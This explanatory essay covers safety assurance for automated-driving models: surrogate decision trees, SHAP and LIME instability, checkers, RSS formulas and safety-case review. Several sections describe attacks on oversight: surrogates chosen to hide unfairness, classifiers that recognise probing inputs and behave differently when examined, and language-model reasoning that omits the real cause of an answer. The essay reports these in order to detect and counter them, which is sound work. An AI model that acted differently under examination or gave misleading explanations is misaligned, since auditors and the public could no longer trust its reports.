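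*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that compares a surrogate with the original model separately for each group of people. The test calculates how often the surrogate reproduces the model's positive decisions and how often it gives a positive decision where the model gave a negative one. If these rates differ greatly between groups, the surrogate may be misleading. In one experiment on criminal records, the researchers forced a decision tree to show half as much difference between two groups, and the test's score quadrupled.

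An assessor can ask for the same comparison for low sun, deep shade and other important conditions. Each condition needs enough images, because 30 images with no disagreement only exclude disagreement rates above about 10 percent under the 3/n rule. Engineers can also fit another tree that predicts where the surrogate and the detector disagree, to look for conditions that nobody thought to compare.

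Shamsabadi and colleagues also proved that an imperfect surrogate understates differences between groups even if nobody has manipulated it. In driving terms, if the surrogate is equally accurate in both conditions, then:

**difference shown by the surrogate = actual difference × (T − F)**

The forest that Ponn and colleagues fitted to RetinaNet reproduced 73 percent of the detector's misses (T) and wrongly predicted misses for 13 percent of its detections (F). If those rates held in every condition, the forest would show only T minus F, or about 60 percent, of any real difference in miss rate between conditions. A detector that missed 20 percent of pedestrians in low sun and 4 percent elsewhere would appear to have a gap of about 10 percentage points instead of 16. Engineers can avoid this error by using the surrogate only to find the condition and taking the miss rate from the detector's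 own results.

### Equally faithful surrogates that disagree

Suppose the detector misses half of the 500 pedestrians in shade. One tree predicts that it misses all of them, and another predicts that it misses none. Each tree is wrong on 250 images, so if they make no other errors, both have a fidelity of 98.75 percent. The first tree would lead a developer to exclude deep shade from the ODD, while the second would suggest that shade is harmless.

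Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on the same diabetes data (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022). The two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but even when they made the same prediction for a patient, SHAP could explain it differently for each model.

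In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) searched for the least and most unfair surrogates at each level of fidelity to find out how much surrogates that meet a fidelity threshold can differ in fairness. The range of unfairness was wider for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted reoffending, so a high-fidelity surrogate was a less reliable guide to the income model's fairness.

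An assessor could request a similar range for a detector. Suppose a developer claims, based on the tree's prediction, that the detector misses at most 2 percent of pedestrians in shade. The developer would search all trees with at least 98 percent fidelity for the ones that predict the lowest and highest miss rates in shade. If those rates were 0 and 100 percent, as in the example above, the original tree would be no evidence for the claim.

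An easier check is to refit the tree on several random samples of the data. A commenter on Mayo's *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post about whether to explain or test black boxes, pointed out that decision trees often fail to replicate across datasets. A rule that appears in only a few of the refitted trees is a weak basis for a safety argument.

### Unstable SHAP and LIME attributions

Explanation methods can also contradict each other about a single model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) used four methods to explain why a network predicted that one patient had diabetes. A gradient-based method ranked family history highest, while SHAP ranked blood glucose highest. Body mass index counted against the prediction according to SHAP but in favour of it according to LIME.

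In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of practitioners said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and the study found no principled method they used to resolve them.

Part of the reason is that the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how the output changes near one input, while SHAP compares the input with a set of reference cases. Changing the reference cases can change the result. In a toy example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other by using the whole population as the reference instead of one group.

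When a detector misses a pedestrian at night, SHAP's explanation can depend on the reference images used for comparison. SHAP may attribute much of the miss to darkness if those images come from all hours of the day, but none of it if they all come from night drives, because darkness then does not distinguish this pedestrian from the others. Both results are correct, but readers cannot interpret them unless the safety case states which reference images were used.

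SHAP also hides how features interact, because it averages over their combinations. In the earlier example, low sun mattered twice as much in some combinations as in others, but it had a single Shapley value. In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a talk on this problem by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors. An extended version of SHAP can represent a model faithfully, but only if it includes interactions among as many features as the model combines. With 15 inputs, that could mean listing 105 pairs, 455 triples and many larger groups, too many for anyone to read usefully.

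Engineers can test for instability by repeating the analysis with other reference images and settings and keeping only the conclusions that hold each time. They should also run a control on random data. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. For a detector, engineers could shuffle the hits and misses, refit the forest and ask a colleague to pick out the real explanations from the two sets. If the colleague can't, the real explanations should not go into the safety case.

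### Correlated conditions

Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian in glare and finds everyone else. The developer has 1,000 images from a test route on which the only westbound street has tram tracks. Glare appears in 100 images, 95 of which also show tram tracks. Another 5 images show tracks without glare. If nobody recorded glare, the fitting algorithm will probably split on tram tracks. The resulting tree mispredicts the detector's behavior on only 10 images, so its fidelity is 99 percent.

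Recording glare may not be enough. If the glare labels are wrong for 20 of the 1,000 images, tram tracks still predict the misses better than the glare labels do.

The mistake becomes serious when the car moves to a city without trams. If glare is equally common there, the detector will miss 100 pedestrians in 1,000 images and the tree will predict none of those misses. The tree's fidelity falls only to 90 percent, which might look like an ordinary loss of accuracy.

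As in the earlier example of visible legs and crossing stripes, only images that show one condition without the other can expose the mistake, and here 10 of the 1,000 images do. A safety case that attributes a failure to one of two conditions should report how many such images there are, and the developer should collect or create more if there are few.

### Retraining and new regions

Developers need to check a surrogate again after each update, but repeating the overall fidelity test is not enough, because a surrogate that was misleading from the start can pass again. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues built a surrogate that made an income-prediction network look fairer than it was, with a fidelity of 95 percent. To imitate software updates, they then measured the surrogate's fidelity to three other types of model trained for the same task, and it was 94, 95 and 93 percent.

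An overall test can also overlook a new weakness. For yes-or-no results on the same images:

**new disagreement rate ≤ old disagreement rate + share of the network's results that changed**

If the tree disagreed with the old detector on 2 percent of the images, and retraining changed 1 percent of the detector's results, the tree disagrees with the new detector on at most 3 percent. But 1 percent of 20,000 images is 200, and all of them could show children at dusk whom only the old version found. Engineers should run both versions on the same images, list every result that changed and sort the list by the tree's branches. They would then see the 200 missed children immediately.

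Engineers need new labelled images for a new region, as De Candido's highway results suggest. They should measure fidelity separately for each branch, especially branches that contained few images from the original region.

### Surrogates chosen to look good

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company could deliberately choose a surrogate that makes its model look better than it is. They fitted short lists of if-then rules to two models and penalised each list for its errors, its length and its unfairness. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who received a positive prediction. With 12 settings and 50 lists per setting, they had up to 600 lists for each model. From those at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

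| Model predicts | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the chosen surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditor might question a fidelity of 75 percent but accept one of 91 percent. In the 2021 study, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tried the same idea with other types of surrogate on four datasets and again cut the apparent unfairness by at least half. Fidelity stayed above 81 percent on the most difficult dataset and above 96 percent on the easiest. It was similar for people whose data was not used to fit the surrogate, so a fresh test set would not usually have exposed the manipulation.

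The same thing could happen at an automated-driving company without any intention to deceive. Engineers might fit hundreds of trees with different depths and inputs and present the one that seems most sensible. If the detector is worse at finding children, but a tree without a branch for children has nearly the same fidelity as one with it, the simpler tree is an attractive choice. Developers should therefore record every tree they fit, and the assessor should be able to fit others to the same results.

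Comparing fidelity across groups also limits manipulation, but only if the threshold is strict. Shamsabadi and colleagues gave a simulated cheat full knowledge of their test and a model with an unfairness of 0.214. With a loose threshold, the cheat could produce a surrogate with no apparent unfairness. With the threshold halved, the cheat could not reduce the surrogate's apparent unfairness below 0.107. Very strict thresholds may reject honest surrogates, because any imperfect surrogate's fidelity will differ somewhat between groups, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes.

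### Networks that behave differently when examined

A company could also manipulate the network itself. LIME and SHAP change an input's features and watch how the output responds, which often produces unrealistic inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They built classifiers that based their decisions on race or sex alone and added a detector for artificial inputs. When it recognised one, the system switched to a harmless rule based on one or two decoy features. The table shows how often this removed the true cause from first place in the explanation:

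| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

The car industry has seen a comparable deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted.

A detector may also respond differently to synthetic images than to real ones by accident, which is more likely than a deliberate attack. To check for this, engineers can train a simple classifier to distinguish the synthetic images from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the detector may be able to distinguish them too, and the surrogate needs testing on real images.

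Rawal and colleagues replicated the attack and developed AXE, a method for recognising the false explanations. AXE finds real cases with similar values for the features that an explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. In ten tests, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones, while one older measure failed in three tests and another in seven. AXE works because it uses only real data, but it would not solve the tram-track problem, since tracks predict the detector's misses almost as well as glare does.

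There is no general way to detect misleading explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a company can mislead auditors who rely on explanations, even when its model's predictions are public. Auditors can compare the company's answers with independent data. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested this approach against several kinds of manipulation and caught the most detectable kind 80 percent of the time. In driving, the independent data could be recordings from public roads that the manufacturer did not select.

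### Do explanations help people find errors?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people notice problems, and the evidence that explanations do this is weak. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that introduced explanation methods, which found that a third evaluated the explanations only anecdotally. They also cite *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its outputs. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

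The participants were not engineers looking for faults, so the result may not apply to a safety team. Still, it is a reason for caution about offering a readable tree as a form of review, because a reviewer may correctly predict the tree's output and still not notice that the output is absurd.

Studies of this kind also have a problem measuring over-reliance. Researchers often count it as over-reliance when a person follows a model's advice that turns out to be wrong. Hullman objects that the person may have been right to follow the advice if it was more likely to be correct than their own guess. A reader of the post who had studied decision tools in acute care added that clinicians usually abandoned them after a month or two. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests that explanations can fail because people ignore them, as well as because people trust them too much.

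A developer could test whether a surrogate helps reviewers find flaws. Engineers would train a detector with a known weakness, for instance by removing people with umbrellas from the training images. One group of reviewers would get the surrogate and another only the ordinary test results. The developer would then record how many reviewers in each group found the weakness, how many false alarms they raised and how confident they were. Such a test is needed because, as Mayo argues, a method's failure to find a flaw is no evidence that the flaw is absent if the method had no chance of revealing it.

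### Why defenders still use them

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to "adversarial" settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. They accept that explanations can help with debugging, where everyone wants to find the fault. A developer's own engineers are usually in that position, but a manufacturer that needs an approval is not, and even an internal safety team may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

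When engineers use a surrogate only to choose tests, a wrong branch does little harm beyond causing an unnecessary test. Disagreement between equally faithful trees is even useful, because the conditions on which they disagree are good candidates for the next test. Choosing tests this way does not require a guarantee, as long as the chosen tests reveal more failures than randomly chosen ones would. This matters because von Luxburg doubts that anyone can give useful guarantees for explanations of complex networks, even in cooperative settings.

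Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. A car can encounter far more scenes than anyone can test, and a surrogate can help the examiner choose which to test. The examiner should fit the surrogate independently, because one selected by the manufacturer could steer the tests away from the detector's weaknesses. Some tests should also be random, to catch conditions that nobody recorded.

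## Putting an interpretable model in the vehicle

When the car itself runs a readable model, whatever an assessor finds in the model is true of the car. The argument needs no fidelity test or transfer step because there is no second model to match. The model's inputs still have to be correct, and the model has to handle every situation in the ODD. A tree with the rule "brake if a pedestrian is less than 30 metres ahead" will brake when its input includes a pedestrian within that distance, but the rule will not trigger if the detector misses the pedestrian.

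### A classifier that listens to the tyres

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Porsche describe an assurance case for an interpretable learned classifier. The classifier uses microphones in the wheel housings to determine whether the road is dry. The car then adapts to the available grip, for example by adjusting its suspension or spoiler.

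In an earlier version, other software limited the effect of the classifier's errors, so ordinary quality management was enough. The developers wanted to relax those limits to get more benefit from the classifier, but this would make its errors more dangerous. They therefore added a safety requirement that the classifier must not report "dry" when the road is not dry, and rated it ASIL B, the second lowest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262.

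During training, an algorithm reduces each recording to a set of features and learns a typical example, or prototype, of each kind of road. In the car, a fitted formula adjusts the "dry" prototype to the current situation. The classifier then measures how far the new sound is from the adjusted prototype and reports "dry" only if the distance is below a threshold.

The prototypes have the same form as the processed audio signals, so engineers could confirm that the prototypes had the known properties of dry and non-dry roads. They could also see that a small change in the sound never causes a sudden, large change in the output, whereas in a neural network it can. This let them study factors such as tread depth with far fewer road tests.

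The analysis also showed that, in some situations, the formula moved the "dry" prototype toward the sounds of non-dry roads, which made the dangerous error more likely. A single prototype also generalised poorly to new types of road surface. Burton and colleagues derived further safety requirements from such limitations and proposed that the component check for unfamiliar sounds while the car is driving.

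Coverage was harder to establish because even this simple function had too many combinations of conditions to test. The team listed properties of the tyres, road and air that could affect the sound, then used expert judgement to reduce the number of combinations, for instance by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. When road tests produced an anomaly that nothing on the list accounted for, they revised the list. They did not settle how detailed the list should be, what error rate they had to demonstrate or when they could stop testing, and they recommended an outside evaluation.

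The classifier also has a safe default, "not dry". If it reports this wrongly, the car is only more cautious than necessary. A pedestrian detector has no safe default, because a car that braked whenever its detector was unsure would endanger the traffic behind it.

### Decision trees that predict an exit

Readable models can also predict what other drivers will do. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) uses decision trees to infer which exit a car will take at a junction. Each tree covers one exit and one manoeuvre, such as turning left, and applies at most seven tests in a row, using nine features that include the car's lane, speed and angle.

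Each answer multiplies a starting likelihood of 0.5. In one example, a car is in the correct lane for going straight on, which multiplies the likelihood by 1.97. The car also points slightly to the left, which multiplies the likelihood by 0.30. The result is 0.291, allowing for rounding. The system combines this likelihood with how often drivers choose that exit, and compares the result with those for the other exits.

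Software can check whether a statement about such a tree holds for every possible input. Brewitt and colleagues tested the statement that, if a car has stopped with no stopped vehicle in front of it, an oncoming vehicle should never lower the tree's estimate of how likely the car is to turn across the oncoming vehicle's lane. The statement held for 44 of 47 trees.

Another statement was that the system should predict going straight on as the most likely outcome for a car in the lane for going straight on. The software found a counterexample in which the system gave a stationary car pointing less than 2 degrees to the left an 80 percent chance of turning left. The researchers considered this prediction reasonable because the car might have slowed down to turn. An assessor could object that the counterexample also includes a stationary vehicle 33 metres ahead, so the car might be joining a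 queue, but the dispute would at least be about the component that makes the prediction rather than a surrogate for it.

The readable trees were about as accurate as a neural network at two of the four sites and slightly less accurate at the other two. But the researchers fitted separate trees for each site and marked the possible exits by hand, so the results do not show how the method would work at an unfamiliar junction. The positions and speeds also came from drone recordings, whereas a car would have to estimate them with its own perception system, which makes errors.

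### A lane-change planner extracted from a network

A planner has to choose the car's actions as well as interpret the scene. In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to drive and then extracted a decision tree to replace it. Fraunhofer IIS's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes the task as overtaking several vehicles, for example on a highway. The car ahead may also pull out to overtake, so the planner has to find the best moment to change lanes.

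The method has three steps:

1. Train the network by trial and error in simulation, with a constraint that forces it to keep a safe distance.
2. Fit a tree to the network's decisions, with three additions that make the tree safer. This builds on the kind of extraction that Bastani and colleagues developed.
3. Translate the tree, the motion of the vehicles and the definition of an accident into logical formulas. Software then searches for a situation that satisfies all of them. If none exists, the tree cannot cause an accident under those assumptions.

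The extracted tree was safer than the network, but as with the repaired Pong tree, this is an improvement only because the tree replaces the network.

The proof uses linearised dynamics, a simplified description of motion in which effects are proportional to their causes. Tyres stop behaving that way near the limit of their grip, so the proof provides little evidence about how the vehicle would behave in an emergency swerve on a wet road.

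Even a small decision tree can be hard to verify once it controls a moving vehicle. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a decision tree stays safe, even for the simplest kind of motion. Software can check safety at discrete steps over a limited period, but this gives a weaker guarantee for a real vehicle. If the gap between two cars closes at 20 metres per second and the software checks their positions every half second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres between checks.

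A tree can also limit a learned planner instead of replacing it. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents these limits as a hierarchy of decision trees that show which actions are allowed. For a three-lane highway on which the car can change its speed, the top-level tree has just under 70 nodes. Many of them cover special cases, such as moving to the right-hand lane and braking before the car hits the vehicle in front. Giving these cases a name makes the tree much smaller, but readers then have to check how the name is defined.

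### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Rules for a checker don't have to come from data. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known one gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

**d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)**

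If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's speed is v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time ρ and then brakes at no less than b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

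Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

**d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres**

An engineer can check every term, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
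| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| The front car is stationary | 65.4 m |
| Perception reports the front car's speed as 22 m/s | 35.1 m |

The last row is an error. If the actual gap were 38 metres, the checker would accept it, although the correct minimum is 40.4 metres. The braking rate is also uncertain because it depends on the road surface. A component like the tyre-noise classifier could help set the rate, but the formula would then rely on another learned component.

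Other checkers use predictions of where people and vehicles could go. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff calculate every position other road users could occupy and remove any lane change that might conflict with those positions. Their planner caused no collisions during training or testing on recorded highway traffic.

### Checkers in current vehicles

Carmakers already combine end-to-end networks with separate safety software. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end network for the main driving task and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel. According to NVIDIA's product description, the classical stack is safety-certified and includes perception as well as planning. It may therefore detect an object that the end-to-end network has missed. But a classical stack can use neural networks to find objects in camera images, in which case only its later stages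 are readable. An assessor would need to know which parts are learned and whether the two stacks use the same sensors.

Waymo (2026) calls its separate AI-based checker non-negotiable for safely expanding driverless operation. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that even the best AI models hallucinate. The checker may catch many such errors, but if its rules are learned, nobody can read them, so the evidence that it works has to come from testing.

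### When planner and checker fail together

To estimate how much a checker can help, suppose a planner makes a hazardous error in 1 of every 1,000 difficult situations, and the checker misses 5 percent of the artificial errors that engineers insert into the planner's output. If it misses the same share of the planner's real errors, the car fails in 0.001 × 0.05 of those situations, or 5 in 100,000.

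If the checker instead misses 60 percent of the errors the planner really makes, the failure rate becomes 0.001 × 0.6, or 6 in 10,000, which is 12 times higher. The 5 percent figure is still correct for the artificial errors, but those were easier to catch.

When a checker misses the same hazard as the planner, the usual reason is that both rely on the same perception system. If low sun prevents that system from detecting a pedestrian on a crossing, the planner continues and the checker approves the plan. A distance formula can't catch the error because it has no pedestrian position to use.

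Engineers therefore have to measure the checker's miss rate on the planner's own errors. By the 3/n rule, they need about 60 independent errors, all caught, to show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is below 5 percent. If the planner makes one error per 1,000 situations, collecting 60 errors takes about 60,000 situations. Testing the planner and checker together would take the same number of situations to show a failure rate below 5 in 100,000. Measuring the checker separately saves work only if engineers can find the planner's real errors faster than they occur in ordinary driving.

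Making the checker stricter causes it to wrongly reject more plans. A checker that examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 would interrupt the car 3.6 times an hour.

### The case for trusting learned parts less

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers should design the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on learned components. They start with the limits of testing. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50 percent. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the level expected of airliners, would take about 115,000 years of testing.

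Engineers avoid this problem in aircraft because they understand the design. If that understanding makes them 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n hours without one are likely. Engineers cannot analyse neural networks in this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby want simpler, conventionally engineered components to guard them. A readable model in the vehicle could serve as such a guard if engineers can analyse it thoroughly enough.

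Their clearest example is a drone that must stay within a certain area. An ordinary navigation system can determine where the drone is, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Neither has to trust the AI. A car is harder to guard because its safety depends on objects around it, and the car needs perception to find them. The paper compares several designs, including these:

| Design | Can engineers assure it? | Main difficulty |
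|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning, with no guard | No | Everything depends on learned parts |
| The same, with a simple conventional backup | Yes | The backup may intervene too often or too harshly |
| A checker that uses the planner's picture of the scene | No | The checker inherits perception errors |
| A checker with its own learned perception | No | Nobody can assure either picture of the scene |
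| Two different perception systems that build one picture, plus a checker and a conventional backup | Yes | Combining the two systems can introduce new errors |

The last design resembles protection at a nuclear power plant, where one system controls the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. The main safety claim depends on the third system. The second makes shutdowns rarer, so it can be useful even if nobody can show that it almost never fails.

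Different perception systems may still fail together because some situations are hard for all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a San Francisco crash in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt any test set would have included such a case. They also see no feasible way to prove that two systems fail independently.

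### Does a checker need equally good perception?

The main objection to this approach is that a checker can only stop the car from hitting things it detects. To prevent every crash the planner might cause, the checker would apparently need perception at least as good as the planner's. The developer would then have to assure a second learned perception system, so adding the checker would not solve the original problem.

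Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. Simple automatic emergency braking can work without learned perception, but it covers only some hazards. They cite a US study that sorted crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which existing braking systems did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. Better perception would cover more hazards and allow gentler reactions, but it would probably require machine learning.

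They reply that a checker can have an easier task. To predict what will happen next, the planner has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked car, and perhaps tell where a pedestrian is looking. The checker may only need to detect that something solid is in the way. It can put a generous safety margin around every object without identifying it.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why this could help. The car first detected the victim, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A checker that tracked unidentified objects would not have depended on those labels, but it would still have needed to estimate her path.

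Ignoring labels can also cause unnecessary braking. If the planner correctly identifies an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it, a checker that detects only an obstruction may brake hard. In the layered design, the middle system could move the car to another lane before the emergency backup reacts.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead and adjust the speed might suit a highway. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise which conditions it is in.

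The objection is therefore strongest for hazards that are not yet in the car's path. Stopping for a solid object takes less understanding than slowing down in case a child runs out from between parked cars. A developer can reasonably claim that a simple checker prevents certain collisions, but not that it makes every plan safe.

### What the car does after a veto

A checker that rejects a plan also needs a safe alternative. Krasowski and colleagues' system switches to a verified fail-safe controller if no safe action remains. In other designs the car might stop on the shoulder, which works only if there is a free shoulder and the car can find it.

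In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the fallback that a developer designed with the one the car can achieve in a particular scene. They use four classes, from T0 (a seamless transfer) to T3 (no achievable fallback). A car designed to pull over reliably might belong in T1. If a blocked shoulder or sun glare means it can only stop in its lane, the evidence might support T2 at best.

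A gap of one class would require the developer to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or narrow the ODD. A gap of two or more would invalidate the claim for those conditions unless the developer changed the design or the ODD. Shinde and colleagues also want developers to report how quickly the car detects the problem and begins its fallback, how often the fallback succeeds, and where the car stops. In the low-sun example, the developer would therefore have to test the fallback in low sun too, because the glare that caused the veto may also hide the shoulder.

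### Monitors that look for heads and legs

Some monitors check perception by looking for concepts that people understand. For example, a rule might require the detector to report a pedestrian whenever there is a head above a pair of legs. If the detector reports nothing, the car can slow down or rely more on another sensor.

The rule is readable, but finding heads and legs in an image usually takes another learned model. Engineers can train that model on the detector's internal values, which needs little extra computing but makes the monitor miss many of the same things the detector misses. If glare has removed the woman from those values, the monitor will find neither her head nor her legs. A separate network with a different type of sensor would be more likely to catch the error. Either way, engineers should measure how often the monitor raises an alarm on pedestrians the detector has missed,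 because high accuracy on all pedestrians can hide poor performance on these.

Monitors can also use the conditions around the car. The fuzzy rules from Salvi and colleagues, described earlier, can warn that the detector tends to be unreliable in the current conditions. This can work even when the pedestrian is invisible, but only if someone recorded the relevant condition in the test data.

THI's *Validation by Design*, a project funded by Audi, describes a different use of deep learning, in which a network identifies readable features and engineers use them to build a classifier they can validate. This helps more if the network only suggests features during development and ordinary code calculates them in the car, because the car then no longer depends on the network. If the network also calculates the features while the car is driving, engineers still have to assure it.

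### Driving models that give their reasons in words

The vision-language driving models mentioned earlier can produce a written explanation along with a trajectory. The end-to-end half of DRIVE AV runs one of these models, Alpamayo. NVIDIA says it provides the contextual reasoning needed in rare situations. This claim is about the model's capability, and it could be true even if the written explanations had no effect on the driving.

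Suppose a model writes "slowing because a pedestrian may step out" and the car slows down. The sentence may have influenced the trajectory, or the model may have slowed for a red light and produced a plausible sentence about the pedestrian. Experiments with language models outside driving have shown that written reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer, so agreement between the words and the action is weak evidence that the stated reason caused the action.

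Engineers can test the connection by changing one part at a time. They could keep the images, replace the sentence with "the road is clear", and let the model continue from there. If the trajectory stays the same, the sentence probably did not control it. They could also remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether both the sentence and the trajectory change. If only the sentence changes, the pedestrian was not the reason the car slowed. These tests would have to cover many scenes, because the sentence might affect the trajectory at a quiet junction but not in an emergency.

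Even if the written reasons do control the car, they could be wrong. A sentence about a pedestrian who isn't there could make the car brake unnecessarily.

The text can still be useful without proof that it causes the action. A simple checker could reject a plan if the text describes yielding but the trajectory accelerates into the junction. It would not catch a plan in which both the text and the trajectory fail to account for the pedestrian.

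## Reviewing a surrogate-based argument, with a worked case

When the network drives the car and the surrogate is used only in the laboratory, an assessor has to judge the transfer step. Published methods for reviewing safety cases cover arguments of every kind, so the assessor first has to work out how to apply them to a surrogate-based argument.

### What general review methods offer

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams, includes a step-by-step review process that Tim Kelly published in 2007. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* describes the last stage of this process as "argument criticism and defeat", in which reviewers look for defeaters.

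Defeaters differ in what they attack. Suppose a developer argues from a decision tree that only fog affects a detector. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, for instance with a test in which the detector also fails in rain. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, perhaps because someone labelled the rain incorrectly. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, on the grounds that the developer might have obtained the same tree even if rain did matter. Reviewers can easily overlook this last kind because the tree and the data may both be correct.

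*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns an AI model rather than a car, recommends that reviewers first read a safety case independently, to avoid groupthink and cover the whole argument. They then divide up the detailed work, such as checking the cited literature.

Independent reading matters because experts often disagree about defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) analysed two experts' ratings of 75 defeaters that a language model had written for an adaptive cruise control system. The experts gave the same reasoning score to 42 of them, about as many as expected by chance. One defeater was the objection that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system. It received full marks for reasoning but none for location, because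 it did not identify the claim it challenged. An assessor who writes only that "the detector is a black box" also fails to identify the challenged claim.

### Seven checks, in order

1. Identify the claim. The assessor writes down what the surrogate is meant to support and why a conclusion about the surrogate should hold for the network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, call this kind of step a substitution: a claim about one object becomes a claim about an equivalent object. A "side claim" has to justify it. Outlines often omit side claims for brevity, but a real safety case needs them. If this one is missing, the developer should supply it before the review continues.

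2. Check that the developer fixed the surrogate before seeing the test data. A dated copy of the tree and a record of who had access to the images would show this. Separate images are still not enough if they all come from the same places. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a probabilistic model of an aircraft that taxis by camera. They used different samples from those that had trained and tested its network, but drew them from the same simulated environments. A condition missing from those environments would be missing from both sets.

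3. Recompute fidelity for each important condition, and separately for the cases in which the network failed. The assessor needs the result for every image, because nobody can recover these figures from an average.

4. Compare the surrogate's inputs with the ODD. Each relevant condition should be among the inputs, and the data should cover its full range. Asaadi and colleagues chose a model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible positions when its inputs are unlike the data behind it, which amounts to a warning. An ordinary decision tree gives no such warning and makes a prediction for any input.

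5. Look for a rival surrogate that fits as well but supports a different conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest building a "counter case" that tries to refute the claim.

6. Confirm that the surrogate describes the version of the network that will run in the car, including any changes made to fit the car's computer.

7. Remove the surrogate from the safety case and see which claims still have enough support.

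The first check determines how much the others matter. An outdated tree does little harm if the developer uses it only to suggest tests, but if the developer uses the tree to justify skipping tests, failing any of the other checks could leave a dangerous condition untested.

### A constructed case with 1,728 combinations

The following case uses the six conditions and the 95 percent requirement from Hawkins's stop-sign detector, but the surrogate, sample sizes and results are invented.

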